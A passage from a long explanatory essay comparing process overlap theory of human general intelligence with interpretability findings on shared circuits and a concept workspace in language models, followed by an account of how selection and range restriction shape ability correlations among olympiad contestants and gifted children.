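Raising her executive total from −2 to +2 would lift her from 10% to 78% on both tests. Better spatial skills would help only with rotation. So if people differ in their executive processes, their scores on the two tests will correlate, even though verbal and spatial skills are unrelated and neither improves the other.

A simulation by Detterman, Petersen and Frey (2016), in *Process Overlap and System Theory*, shows how strong this effect can be. They gave each of 2,500 simulated people nine independent elements. Every test used the same three central elements and two outer ones, and a person's score was the value of the weakest of the five. The nine tests correlated at 0.65 on average. Half the pairs of tests also shared an outer element, which accounts for some of this correlation, but the average fell to 0.44 when the tests used only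 one central element.

### Why *g* resembles fluid reasoning

In factor analyses, *g* is almost impossible to tell apart from fluid reasoning. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the correlation between the two was always at least 0.93, and the study best able to detect a difference found none. Random sampling doesn't explain this, unless reasoning tests happen to use more bonds than any other tests do.

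According to process overlap theory, fluid reasoning correlates strongly with *g* because both mostly reflect executive processes. A puzzle made of abstract patterns requires little vocabulary or specialised knowledge, so success depends mostly on executive processes. When a researcher combines many different tests to measure *g*, strengths and weaknesses in specialised skills largely cancel out, leaving mostly executive differences. Working memory should correlate strongly with fluid reasoning for the same reason, and two analyses that pooled earlier studies put that correlation at 0.72 and 0.85.

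Kovacs and Conway still maintain that *g* and fluid reasoning differ, partly because another analysis found that working memory correlated with *g* at only 0.48. Deary, Cox and Ritchie point out that the 0.85 and the 0.48 come from the same data. The researchers who obtained the lower figure had fixed some of the loadings in advance, and the correlation with *g* rose substantially when others estimated those loadings from the data. The gap between the two figures is therefore poor evidence that *g* and fluid reasoning differ.

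The theory also offers an explanation for why people's slowest responses in reaction time tests correlate with *g* more strongly than their fastest ones, almost twice as strongly in one study. Slow responses often result from lapses of attention, so they reflect executive processes more than quick responses do.

### Are correlations weaker among high scorers?

Spearman reported in 1927 that mental tests correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers. Psychologists call this the law of diminishing returns. Process overlap theory predicts it, but Thomson's additive model doesn't.

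Kovacs and Conway explain that weak executive processes hide differences in specialised skills. This explanation is not quite complete, because the chance of meeting a test's executive demands is multiplied by the chance of meeting its specialised ones. If everyone in a group had the same executive level, the two tests would be uncorrelated however low that level was. The correlation depends on how much the chance of meeting the executive demands varies relative to its average. Moving from −3 to −1 on the executive total raises this chance more than fivefold, from 5% to 27%, while moving from +1 to +3 raises it by less than a third, from 73% to 95%.

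Suppose half of a weak group is at −3 and half at −1, half of a strong group is at +1 and half at +3, and everyone's verbal and spatial totals are independently −1 or +1. Success rates on long verbal and spatial tests would then correlate at 0.61 in the weak group and 0.07 in the strong one, by a calculation that is not in their paper. Researchers usually divide people by their test scores, which makes the contrast less extreme. When Detterman and colleagues split their imaginary people at the median score, the average correlation was 0.51 in the lower half and 0.27 in the upper half.

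The pattern is much weaker in real data. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* reports that a meta-analysis confirmed the tendency, but that only a little more than half of its studies did so directly. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, analysed British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with about 800 to more than 4,000 children per analysis. The first principal component explained more variance in the lower-ability half at every age, as the theory predicts. But most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and the exceptions were at age 7, mainly among girls.

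Tests that are too easy for able people could also produce some of the difference, just as saturated benchmarks can among AI models.

The kind of test in which the pattern appears is a more serious problem for the theory. *Bridge Over Troubled Water* (Colom, Chuderski and Santarnecchi, 2016), another commentary, describes a study of 4,253 people that found a marked difference between low and high scorers on tests of acquired knowledge but a very weak one on tests of fluid reasoning. Process overlap theory predicts the opposite, because reasoning tests make the heaviest executive demands. The researchers suggested that differences in education between low and high scorers might explain the result.

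### Is attention really the bottleneck?

If most tests draw on attention control, people who are better at it should reason better. They do in some studies, but the strength of the relationship depends on how researchers measure attention control. Conway and colleagues describe two leading approaches. Randall Engle's group treats attention control as one broad ability, while Akira Miyake's group distinguishes three abilities: switching between tasks, updating what is in working memory, and inhibiting automatic responses.

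Colom and colleagues argue that executive control explains little about fluid reasoning and that storage capacity, the amount a person can hold in mind at once, explains far more. In one study they cite, fluid reasoning correlated at 0.39 with inhibition and at 1.0 with short-term storage. In another, fluid reasoning was significantly related to updating but not to inhibition or switching. Updating tasks also require storage, so that result gives the executive account little support. In a third study, attention control accounted for only 7% of the variance in fluid reasoning that nothing else in the analysis explained.

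The 7% understates the role of attention, since it leaves out whatever attention control shares with memory. Conway and colleagues also note that classic attention tasks, which psychologists designed for experiments, measure differences between people badly. But the correlation of 0.39 already allows for random error, so unreliable tests can't easily explain why it is so much lower than the correlation for storage.

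Colom and colleagues also question the evidence from interrupted memory tests. They say that plain memory tests predict fluid reasoning just as well when researchers score them properly, and that interrupted tests had seemed better because of a poor scoring method. They add that Duncan's experiment can't explain differences among people of above-average ability, because almost none of them ignored the sign.

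Overlap could still produce the positive manifold if storage were the bottleneck. The formula would work just as well with storage as the demand that most tests share, but Kovacs and Conway would have been wrong about which process it is. Conway and colleagues concede that the original theory did not specify which processes the executive system contains or how they are related.

### Does the theory restate *g*?

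Deary, Cox and Ritchie think that executive processes are nearly *g* under a different name. Psychologists measure them with tests similar to those for *g*, and one well-known study found that working memory and reasoning were nearly identical. It isn't much progress to explain *g* by something researchers can hardly distinguish from it, and the critics want evidence of a mechanism in the brain. Their objection is strong against the claim that executive processes cause the correlations, but weaker against the formula, which makes a prediction about high and low scorers that a simple one-factor model doesn't.

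Ackerman (2016), in *Process Overlap and g Do Not Adequately Account for a General Factor of Intelligence*, raises nearly the opposite problem, a test that measures *g* well without depending much on working memory. In a sample of college students, a completion test, which mainly measures verbal fluency and memory, correlated at 0.62 with general ability, compared with 0.58 for a standard test of abstract reasoning and 0.55 for a set of working-memory tests. Yet the completion test correlated with the working-memory tests at only 0.39. The differences among the first three correlations are small, but if tests shared mainly executive processes, a test only modestly related to working memory should not correlate so strongly with general ability.

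Deary, Cox and Ritchie also tested two of the theory's claims on the Lothian Birth Cohort, a group of Scottish people born in 1936. If executive processes depend on the frontal lobes, tests should correlate more strongly in people whose frontal lobes have shrunk. The researchers had brain scans and scores on 13 tests for 681 members, whose average age was nearly 73. The general factor explained an estimated 53% of the variance in people with the most shrinkage and 29% in those with the least. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the estimates were so uncertain that it could be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would not specifically support process overlap theory, because people with more shrinkage would be expected to score lower, and Spearman's law predicts stronger correlations among low scorers, whatever causes that pattern.

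The other test concerned the claim that fluid reasoning has a consistent location in the brain and *g* does not. The researchers measured each with different cognitive tests and correlated the scores with the size of various frontal and parietal regions. The two sets of correlations were almost the same, which counts against the claim. But the scores for *g* and fluid reasoning correlated at 0.98. Two measures that similar will usually have similar correlations with anything else, so the comparison was unlikely to distinguish them.

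### An IQ score as an index

According to process overlap theory, *g* summarizes test performance but doesn't produce it. A consumer price index is a similar summary, calculated from the prices of bread, rent, fuel and many other things. It is a useful measure of how expensive life has become, but a rise in the index doesn't make bread more expensive. The prices change for their own reasons, some of which, such as the cost of oil, affect many of them at once.

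Kovacs and Conway compare *g* with general health and socioeconomic status, which also combine many measures. An IQ score can therefore predict how well someone will do at school without being the cause. In their theory, the causes are the executive and specialised processes a person uses to answer each question. They regard verbal and spatial abilities as real and deny only that a further general ability underlies them.

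If this is right, a psychologist can learn little from a low score about what has gone wrong. Detterman and colleagues showed this by severely weakening one central element in half of their imaginary people and a different one in the rest. A statistical program given all nine test scores did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. Both weaknesses lowered scores on every test, although they had different causes and would need different remedies.

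Kovacs and Conway also argue that *g* must have several independent sources because very simple mental tasks don't correlate with one another, although each correlates with IQ at up to about 0.30. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if a single cause correlated at 0.3 with each of two tasks, the tasks would correlate with each other at only 0.09, which a small study could easily miss.

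Deary, Cox and Ritchie prefer the idea, described earlier, that *g* reflects the general condition of the brain. In the Lothian data, skull capacity and a genetic score for education were each related to what four broad abilities had in common, and also had some links to particular abilities. This pattern fits their proposal, but it could also arise if brain size and genes affected executive processes that many tests share.

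## Shared components inside language models

If the sampling account is right, different tests should rely on the same parts of a mind. Researchers have tested this in language models by tracing components and switching them off, and found that similar tasks share many components, while dissimilar tasks, such as grammar and arithmetic, share few. The best candidate for a component that many dissimilar tasks share is a small "workspace" that holds concepts while a model works with them.

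### Tracing components and switching them off

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, simple units whose activity is a single number. The components a model relies on for a particular task form a circuit.

To find a circuit, researchers compare two versions of a problem, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They run the model on the first version, replace one neuron's activity with its value from the second, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from 66 towards 22. Repeating this for every neuron in a large model would take too long, so they often estimate all the effects at once:

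effect ≈ (activity in version 2 − activity in version 1) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron)

This shortcut, attribution patching, gives every neuron a score, and the highest-scoring neurons make up the circuit. Researchers then count how many neurons two circuits share, switch off one circuit, and test whether the model gets worse at the other circuit's task.

The method researchers use to switch off a neuron can affect their results. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for setting neurons to zero. This can leave the rest of the network with patterns of activity unlike any it normally receives, which may damage performance whatever those neurons usually do. It is safer to replace a neuron's activity with its activity on another version of the same problem.

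### The same arithmetic in different forms

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence of sharing in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the other, it had to name the colour of an object on a list. The circuits for the two tasks had about 78% of their attention heads in common. But the tasks are more alike than they look, because both require picking out one item from the text and ignoring the others.

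Later work found shared components in some cases but not in others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components will or won't be shared in a new setting. It found that symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task shared some components, but both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared components may have handled the answer rather than the reasoning.

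Arithmetic is the best-studied case. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that models use a small core of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems, while less important neurons tend to be specific to one format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The overlap below is the number of neurons in both the digit and word circuits divided by the number in at least one of them.

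| Format | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (44 + 22 =) | – | 87.4% |
| English words | 14.5% | 36.4% |
| Spanish words | 7.8% | 17.9% |
| Italian words | 6.9% | 6.8% |

Someone who can add 44 and 22 can normally solve the same problem when it is put into words, but these models often couldn't. When a model made little use of its digit circuit on a verbal problem, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. The circuit seems close to necessary for these problems, but not sufficient.

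### Separate systems for different kinds of thinking

Components shared between two ways of writing a sum can't explain why arithmetic correlates with vocabulary. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared a much more varied set of 46 tasks, covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. They traced the neurons behind each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, keeping the most important 0.1%.

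The neurons for tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average, and those for tasks of different kinds by 3.0%. The researchers then disrupted each task's neurons and tested the model on all the other tasks.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
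| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Social reasoning may include several abilities that share components. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested 20 models and concluded that working out what other people believe and working out what a speaker means rely on some of the same units.

These results bear on the search for an AI counterpart to the brain's multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that are active during many kinds of difficult task. Han and colleagues match their formal-reasoning tasks to this network. But under process overlap theory, the counterpart would have to serve demanding tasks of every kind, and disrupting the formal-reasoning neurons barely affected physical or social reasoning. Han and colleagues also describe an earlier search, based on a method from brain imaging, that found neurons that language tasks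 depend on but had mixed results for reasoning.

The small overlap between unlike tasks is also a problem for the sampling account of AI scores. If each task relies on 1,000 equally important neurons, an overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks share about 58 of them, and by Thomson's dice formula their scores would correlate at only 0.06. Scores on two tasks of the same kind would correlate at 0.23. Epoch AI found far higher correlations between benchmarks, 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them. This comparison is rough and isn't in the paper, but it suggests that something other than these neurons, such as model size, produces most of the correlation.

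However, the method could have missed a general component, because it detects only neurons whose activity differs between the two versions of a problem. A component that keeps track of the instructions would do the same thing in both versions, so its estimated effect would be zero even if every task depended on it.

### A workspace for some tasks but not others

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues used a different method and found something closer to a general system. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average across 1,000 texts. They could then look for these patterns while the model worked on a problem.

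About 25 of the patterns are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a shared store whose contents many specialised processes can access.

For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In another test, they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and replaced the pattern for the English word "big" with the one for "long". The model then gave the Chinese word for "long". The same internal concept can therefore serve tasks in different languages.

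The model can also use the same internal representation to answer different questions. Replacing its representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change, so the sharing is far from complete. The replacements worked badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the method doesn't identify them well.

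Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text, across a range of middle layers, and tested the model on fourteen tasks. They left alone any word that the model was already likely to produce next.

| Effect of removing the workspace | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | MMLU multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
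| Large loss, to well below the level of the smaller model Haiku 4.5 | Two-step reasoning, analogies, decoding simple ciphers, translation, summarising, trivia questions, writing sonnets |
| Depends on how the model answers | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K), which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps |

The model could still write fluently and predict most ordinary text. In a separate test, replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made the model misidentify the language of a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

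Process overlap theory predicts a pattern like the one in the second row of the table, where different tasks get worse together because they share a system for handling intermediate results. Like human working memory, the workspace also has a limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in it at any one point. The model also had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept, much as people do in interrupted memory tests.

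The first row is harder to reconcile with the theory's explanation of the AI general factor. Most of the tests Ilić and Gignac used came from MMLU. If Sonnet 4.5 can answer MMLU questions without its workspace, differences in the workspace probably don't cause most of the correlations they found. But the models they studied were older and mostly much smaller, and may have answered the questions differently.

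The type of answer may also explain part of the split. Removing the workspace had little effect on tasks that mainly required the model to choose among given answers, apply a label or copy words from a passage, but it impaired performance on tasks that required the model to produce something new. For example, trivia questions and MMLU both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU provides the possible answers. Because the researchers identified the workspace by its effect on the words a model will produce, removing it may interfere with preparing a long answer even if the reasoning is intact. Testing the same questions with and without answer choices would help separate these explanations.

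The method also detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, so a task that seems independent of the workspace may use a part of it that the method can't detect. *J-Space*, an independent account of the work, reproduces a small example on an openly available model but doesn't test the fourteen-task result.

### Theories that build abilities from many small skills

Two theories of language models explain abilities as combinations of many small skills, much like Thomson's bonds, but only one works the way his model does.

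Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and a larger model has room for more of them. If the *k*th quantum in this order helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1), then after a model has learned *n* quanta

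remaining error ∝ *n*^−α

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the error falls with model size in the same way. This would explain the first term of the scaling law given earlier, *a*/*N*^α.

In Thomson's model, two people can each have elements that the other lacks, but in the quantization model, a larger language model has learned everything a smaller one has and more. Models would therefore rank in the same order on different tests even if the tests shared no skills. Suppose one model has learned the first 1,000 quanta and another the first 2,000. A history test needs quanta 500, 900, 1,500 and 1,900, and a programming test needs 700, 1,100, 1,600 and 2,500. The smaller model has two of the four quanta for history and one of the four for programming, while the larger has all four for history and three for programming. The number of quanta learned acts as a common cause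 of both scores, so the theory is closer to Spearman's than to Thomson's.

This depends on all models learning in the same order. Adding more code to the training text would make programming skills more useful for prediction, so the model should learn them earlier. Models trained on different text would then specialize in different skills, which would weaken the correlations.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Larger networks solved more of the subtasks, roughly in order of how common they were. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved fairly suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly. On real text, most individual predictions improved at several model sizes rather than at just one, which suggests that each relies on several quanta.

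Later research supports parts of the theory. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that found sudden improvements on particular groups of examples, hidden by a smooth average. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, and that the quanta researchers recover from real models often don't correspond to recognisable skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive a scaling law for limited data, which extends the theory but doesn't confirm that quanta exist.

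*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) is closer to Thomson's theory. It assumes that understanding any piece of text requires *k* skills drawn at random from a very large collection. For instance, understanding a sentence may require both resolving an ambiguous pronoun and knowing something about cars or cooking. From assumptions like these, the paper shows that a model whose prediction error falls must be improving at combinations of skills as well as at single ones.

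Such random sampling could produce very high correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that 1,000 skills vary independently across models, and that each benchmark has 1,000 questions that each draw on five skills at random. If a model's score is the sum of its levels on the skills used, two such benchmarks would correlate at 5²/(5² + 5), or 0.83, even though nothing makes some models better overall. (Each skill comes up five times on average, and the 5 added in the denominator is the variance of that number.) This example is not from the paper, and real benchmarks are less random, since a mathematics test draws mostly on mathematical skills. Arora and Goyal's result also follows from their assumptions about text, so it can't establish that real text fits them. Studies cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* found that models tend to learn component tasks before the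 tasks that combine them. This fits the theory, but it would also be expected under many others.

### Does the weaker skill set the limit?

In process overlap theory, a person's chance of solving a problem is the product of their chances of meeting each kind of demand involved, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in AI in *Law of the Weakest Link*. They scored 17 models that were current in 2024 on single abilities, such as coding and image recognition, and on tasks that need two abilities at once. In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two abilities differed by more than 3 points out of 100. In 38 of these, the model scored lower on the tasks needing both abilities than on either ability alone. In the other 20, its score on those tasks fell between the two single-ability scores, closer to the lower one.

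Part of this may reflect the choice of tasks. For example, image recognition was nearly always weaker than reasoning, and the combined scores may have followed it because the combined tasks depend mostly on reading the image correctly. Coding and reasoning are a better test because either could be the weaker ability. In the published scores, reasoning was weaker by more than 3 points in three models, and coding was weaker by that much in five. The combined score was closer to the weaker ability in all eight, and on average 0.3 points below it. This supports the claim that the weaker ability sets the limit, whichever it is.

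It doesn't show that the abilities multiply. Zhong and colleagues also gave some models standing instructions designed to improve a single ability. Instructions for reasoning raised Claude 3 Haiku's reasoning score from 56.81 to 59.66 but lowered its image score, the weaker of the two, from 51.00 to 50.01. The product of the two scores rose by 3%, but the combined score fell by 7%. In nine of the ten cases where one ability improved and the other declined, the combined score rose or fell with the weaker ability.

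A rule in which the lowest score sets the limit fits these results better than one in which scores multiply, but the results are weak evidence against the multiplicative rule because each ability or combination was tested with only 100 prompts and the scores rate answer quality, not the probability of success. The combined scores also depended on the judge, clustering slightly below the weaker ability's score when a GPT model rated the answers and slightly above it when a Claude model did.

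### Do the shared parts work better in some models?

A shared component can make models' scores correlate only if it varies between models, as model size does. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of shared neurons in all six of their models. This is evidence of how abilities tend to be organised in such models, but it doesn't explain why some models are better than others at many tasks.

De Varda and colleagues found that, among 13 models, those whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more were also more accurate on the English problems (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, and the Italian result could easily be due to chance. With so few models, even the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.92. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so larger size may have increased both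 overlap and accuracy.

The workspace may also differ between models. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to concentrate on a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the larger models tended to be better at keeping the concept active. If larger models generally have better workspaces, size is still the common cause, and a better workspace is one of the ways it raises many scores together.

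Researchers could test this by weakening the workspace by different amounts in copies of one model. The copies' scores on translation, analogies and ciphers should then correlate, while their MMLU scores should hardly vary. Gurnee and colleagues' light, medium and heavy removals come close to this experiment. But the experiment would show only that differences in a shared component can produce correlations. To find out whether such differences do so in practice, researchers would have to measure the workspace in many models of similar size and age, and check whether models with better workspaces do better on the tasks that depend on it.

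## Selection: who reaches olympiad level, and which AI models do

A teenager who competes at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has come through years of lessons, contests and training camps, which turned away many people for reasons other than a lack of mathematical ability. A language model that scores as well on the IMO problems has not been through this selection. This matters because selection can weaken, hide or reverse the correlation between two abilities without changing anything in a mind or a network.

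### Four standard deviations above average

Suppose mathematical ability correlates at 0.5 with some other ability, and both are normally distributed. Only about one person in 32,000 is more than 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics. People at that level will on average be 0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above average in the other ability, which is higher than about 98% of the population.

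Individuals vary around this expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. Someone who is only average in the other ability is 2/0.87 = 2.3 of these standard deviations below the expectation, and about 1% of people at this level fall that low. About 1% also exceed the expectation by at least that distance, which makes them as exceptional in the other ability as in mathematics. Nearly everyone at this level is therefore above average in the other ability but less exceptional than in mathematics.

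If an ability correlates at 0.5 with mathematics, someone at olympiad level in mathematics has about a 1% chance of being equally exceptional in that ability, which is about 330 times the chance for a person picked at random. But across ten such abilities, the same person has up to a one in ten chance of being below average in at least one.

Real correlations with mathematics are often a little lower than 0.5. Based on the average correlations that Niileksela and colleagues found, a person this good at mathematics should be about 2.1 standard deviations above average in fluid reasoning, 1.7 in acquired knowledge and 1.6 in short-term working memory. These estimates assume that the relationship stays linear this far from the average, which ordinary test batteries can't confirm because hardly anyone who takes them is at that level.

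### Why correlations shrink among the best

If mathematics and another ability correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they correlate much more weakly in a group whose members are all good at mathematics. Psychologists call this range restriction. Each extra standard deviation in mathematics still predicts an extra half a standard deviation in the other ability, but the members differ little in mathematics, so those differences explain little of how they differ in the other ability.

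Let *r* be the correlation in the population and *u* the group's spread in mathematics as a fraction of the normal spread. The part of the other ability that mathematics predicts has a spread of *ru*, and the rest keeps its spread of √(1 − *r*²). The correlation within the group is therefore

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.3, this is 0.15/0.88, or 0.17. Selecting the top 1% leaves a spread of about 0.3.

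| Group, chosen by mathematics score | Spread in mathematics | Correlation with the other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Top 1 in 32,000 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The top 1% in mathematics average 1.3 standard deviations above the population in the second ability, just because they were selected for mathematics. But a researcher who studied only this group might conclude that the two abilities are barely related.

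Chess may be an example. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found that chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with acquired knowledge and 0.25 with short-term memory. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. The researchers suggested that the best players represent "a winnowed distribution of cognitive ability" (quoted in ACSH's *Chess Success*).

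By the formula above, selection alone would reduce the correlation from 0.32 to 0.14 only if ranked players' reasoning varied 42% as much as unranked players'. If unranked players varied as much as the general population, which has a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the standard deviation among ranked players would be about 6. A group that uniform seems unlikely, so something else probably contributes. Experienced players may rely on positions they have learned where beginners have to reason. Burgoyne and colleagues also found a lower correlation in adults (0.11) than in young players (0.32), which fits this explanation.

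Scientists do well on intelligence tests partly because universities choose students by similar tests, but chess clubs don't require an entrance exam. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) found that chess players still outscore non-players on tests of abilities related to intelligence, so academic selection can't be the only reason experts score well. The comparison doesn't show whether able people are more likely to take up chess and stay with it, or whether chess improves their scores.

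### When a filter accepts talent or training

Kell and Wai (2019) point out in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that the correlation between height and performance among professional basketball players is close to zero and sometimes negative. Range restriction explains why the correlation is small, but it can't explain a negative one, because *r*′ always has the same sign as *r*. A negative correlation can arise when people get in through a combination of advantages. A short player needs exceptional skill to reach the professional league, while a very tall one can get there with less.

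Suppose a mathematics squad rates each child who applies from 0 to 3 for talent and from 0 to 3 for training. Every combination of ratings is equally common among the applicants, so talent and training are unrelated. The squad admits anyone whose ratings add up to at least 5. The only combinations that qualify are 2 for talent with 3 for training, 3 with 2, and 3 with 3. Any member with a 2 on one rating therefore has a 3 on the other, and within the squad talent and training correlate at −0.5.

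Brassard (2022) uses this kind of filter in *‘Talented fighters are lazy!’* to explain his impression that the combat athletes who learned fastest were less willing to work hard. This pattern can appear even if talent doesn't make anyone lazy, because talented fighters can succeed with less work, while untalented fighters who don't work hard never become successful enough to be noticed.

A more selective filter creates a stronger false trade-off. If talent and training are independent, equally important and normally distributed, their correlation is −0.71 among people in the top 10% on the sum of the two, and −0.82 among those in the top 1%. Other influences weaken the effect. For example, adding a third, equally important factor such as luck changes the correlation between talent and training among the top 1% to −0.43.

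### What the olympiad's filters guarantee

Each country sends up to six contestants to the IMO, all under 20 and not yet at university. In the United States, the best scorers in an open competition take a second exam, and the top 500 qualify for the national olympiad. Test results and training camps then determine the team. At the IMO, contestants attempt six problems in geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics.

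No study has measured which other strengths each stage guarantees, but much follows from what the stages demand.

| Filter | What nearly every contestant must have | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National rounds | Skill at unfamiliar problems, careful proofs and long concentration | Essay writing, laboratory work and cooperation |
| Years of preparation | Persistence and the ability to learn from mistakes | How quickly the contestant would learn a different subject |
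| Schooling | Basic literacy and knowledge of school mathematics | Strength in history, languages or science |
| Language | The ability to read a precise question and write a clear argument | A large vocabulary or persuasive writing |
| Motivation | A lasting interest in mathematical problems | Effort on tasks that bore the contestant |
| Family and national support | Time, teaching and a way into the contest | Any particular ability |

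The last filter excludes many people. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) reports that high-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supply 48% of IMO contestants and 64% of gold medallists. Some of the support that helps a child reach the olympiad, such as a good school and parents with time to help, probably improves other abilities too, which may partly explain medallists' other strengths.

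### What becomes of olympiad contestants

Agarwal and Gaule traced the mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who competed at the olympiad between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success best.

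So scores still predict success within this highly selected group, partly because the group is more varied than it sounds. Getting onto the team is much harder in some countries than in others, and the scores have a standard deviation of 11 points around an average of 16.

Gold medallists were also fifty times as likely as PhD graduates of the top ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. That ratio is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal.

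Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% less mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same olympiad score, and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule consider the joint filter as one possible explanation. If contestants from poorer countries trained harder because success could change their lives, the same score would imply less talent. But rich countries probably have better training camps and materials, so the same score could instead imply more talent in contestants from poorer countries. In that case, weak universities and the need to earn money would be holding back contestants who were, if anything, more able. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

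A contestant's career in mathematics says little about their other abilities. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) provides better evidence by matching the medallists of five science olympiads to the winners of 126 prizes across mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and engineering. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists won at least one of these prizes, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates. IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, while informatics olympiad contestants won 10 across all fields and physics olympiad contestants won 9.

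This suggests that mathematical talent is useful in other sciences, but the comparison favours the IMO, which is 30 years older than the informatics olympiad and has had more time to produce prize-winners. IMO contestants won roughly 88 prizes altogether, about seven in eight of them for mathematics. That concentration may reflect their interests as much as their abilities, since few people who love mathematics enough to reach the olympiad go on to study biology.

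### Mathematically precocious children

Researchers can avoid selecting people by their success if they choose them by ability in childhood and follow them into adulthood. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done this since the early 1970s, using the SAT, an American university admission test, to find exceptionally able 12- and 13-year-olds. Kell and Wai compare what three of its cohorts had achieved as adults.

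| Childhood ability | Doctorate | At least one scientific publication | At least one patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 24% | 21% | 5% |
| Top 0.5% | 31% | 32% | 13% |
| Top 0.01% | 44% | 24% | 15% |

About 2% of Americans have a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent. Ability differences seem to matter even among the top 1%, though publications don't follow this pattern. Kell and Wai use these results to argue against the popular claim that intelligence makes no difference beyond an IQ of about 120.

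Despite the study's name, children could enter it through either mathematics or verbal ability. Children in the most selective cohort needed at least 700 in the mathematics section or 630 in the verbal one. Most children admitted under this kind of rule have lopsided profiles. If each threshold admitted one child in 10,000 and the two scores correlated at 0.5, only about 2% of the children who qualified in mathematics would also qualify on verbal ability, or about 10% if the correlation were 0.7. These percentages are calculations, not results from the study. Most of the children who qualified in mathematics would still be well above average verbally, as the earlier arithmetic implies, and would look lopsided mainly because their mathematics scores were so extreme.

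### Do young stars become adult stars?

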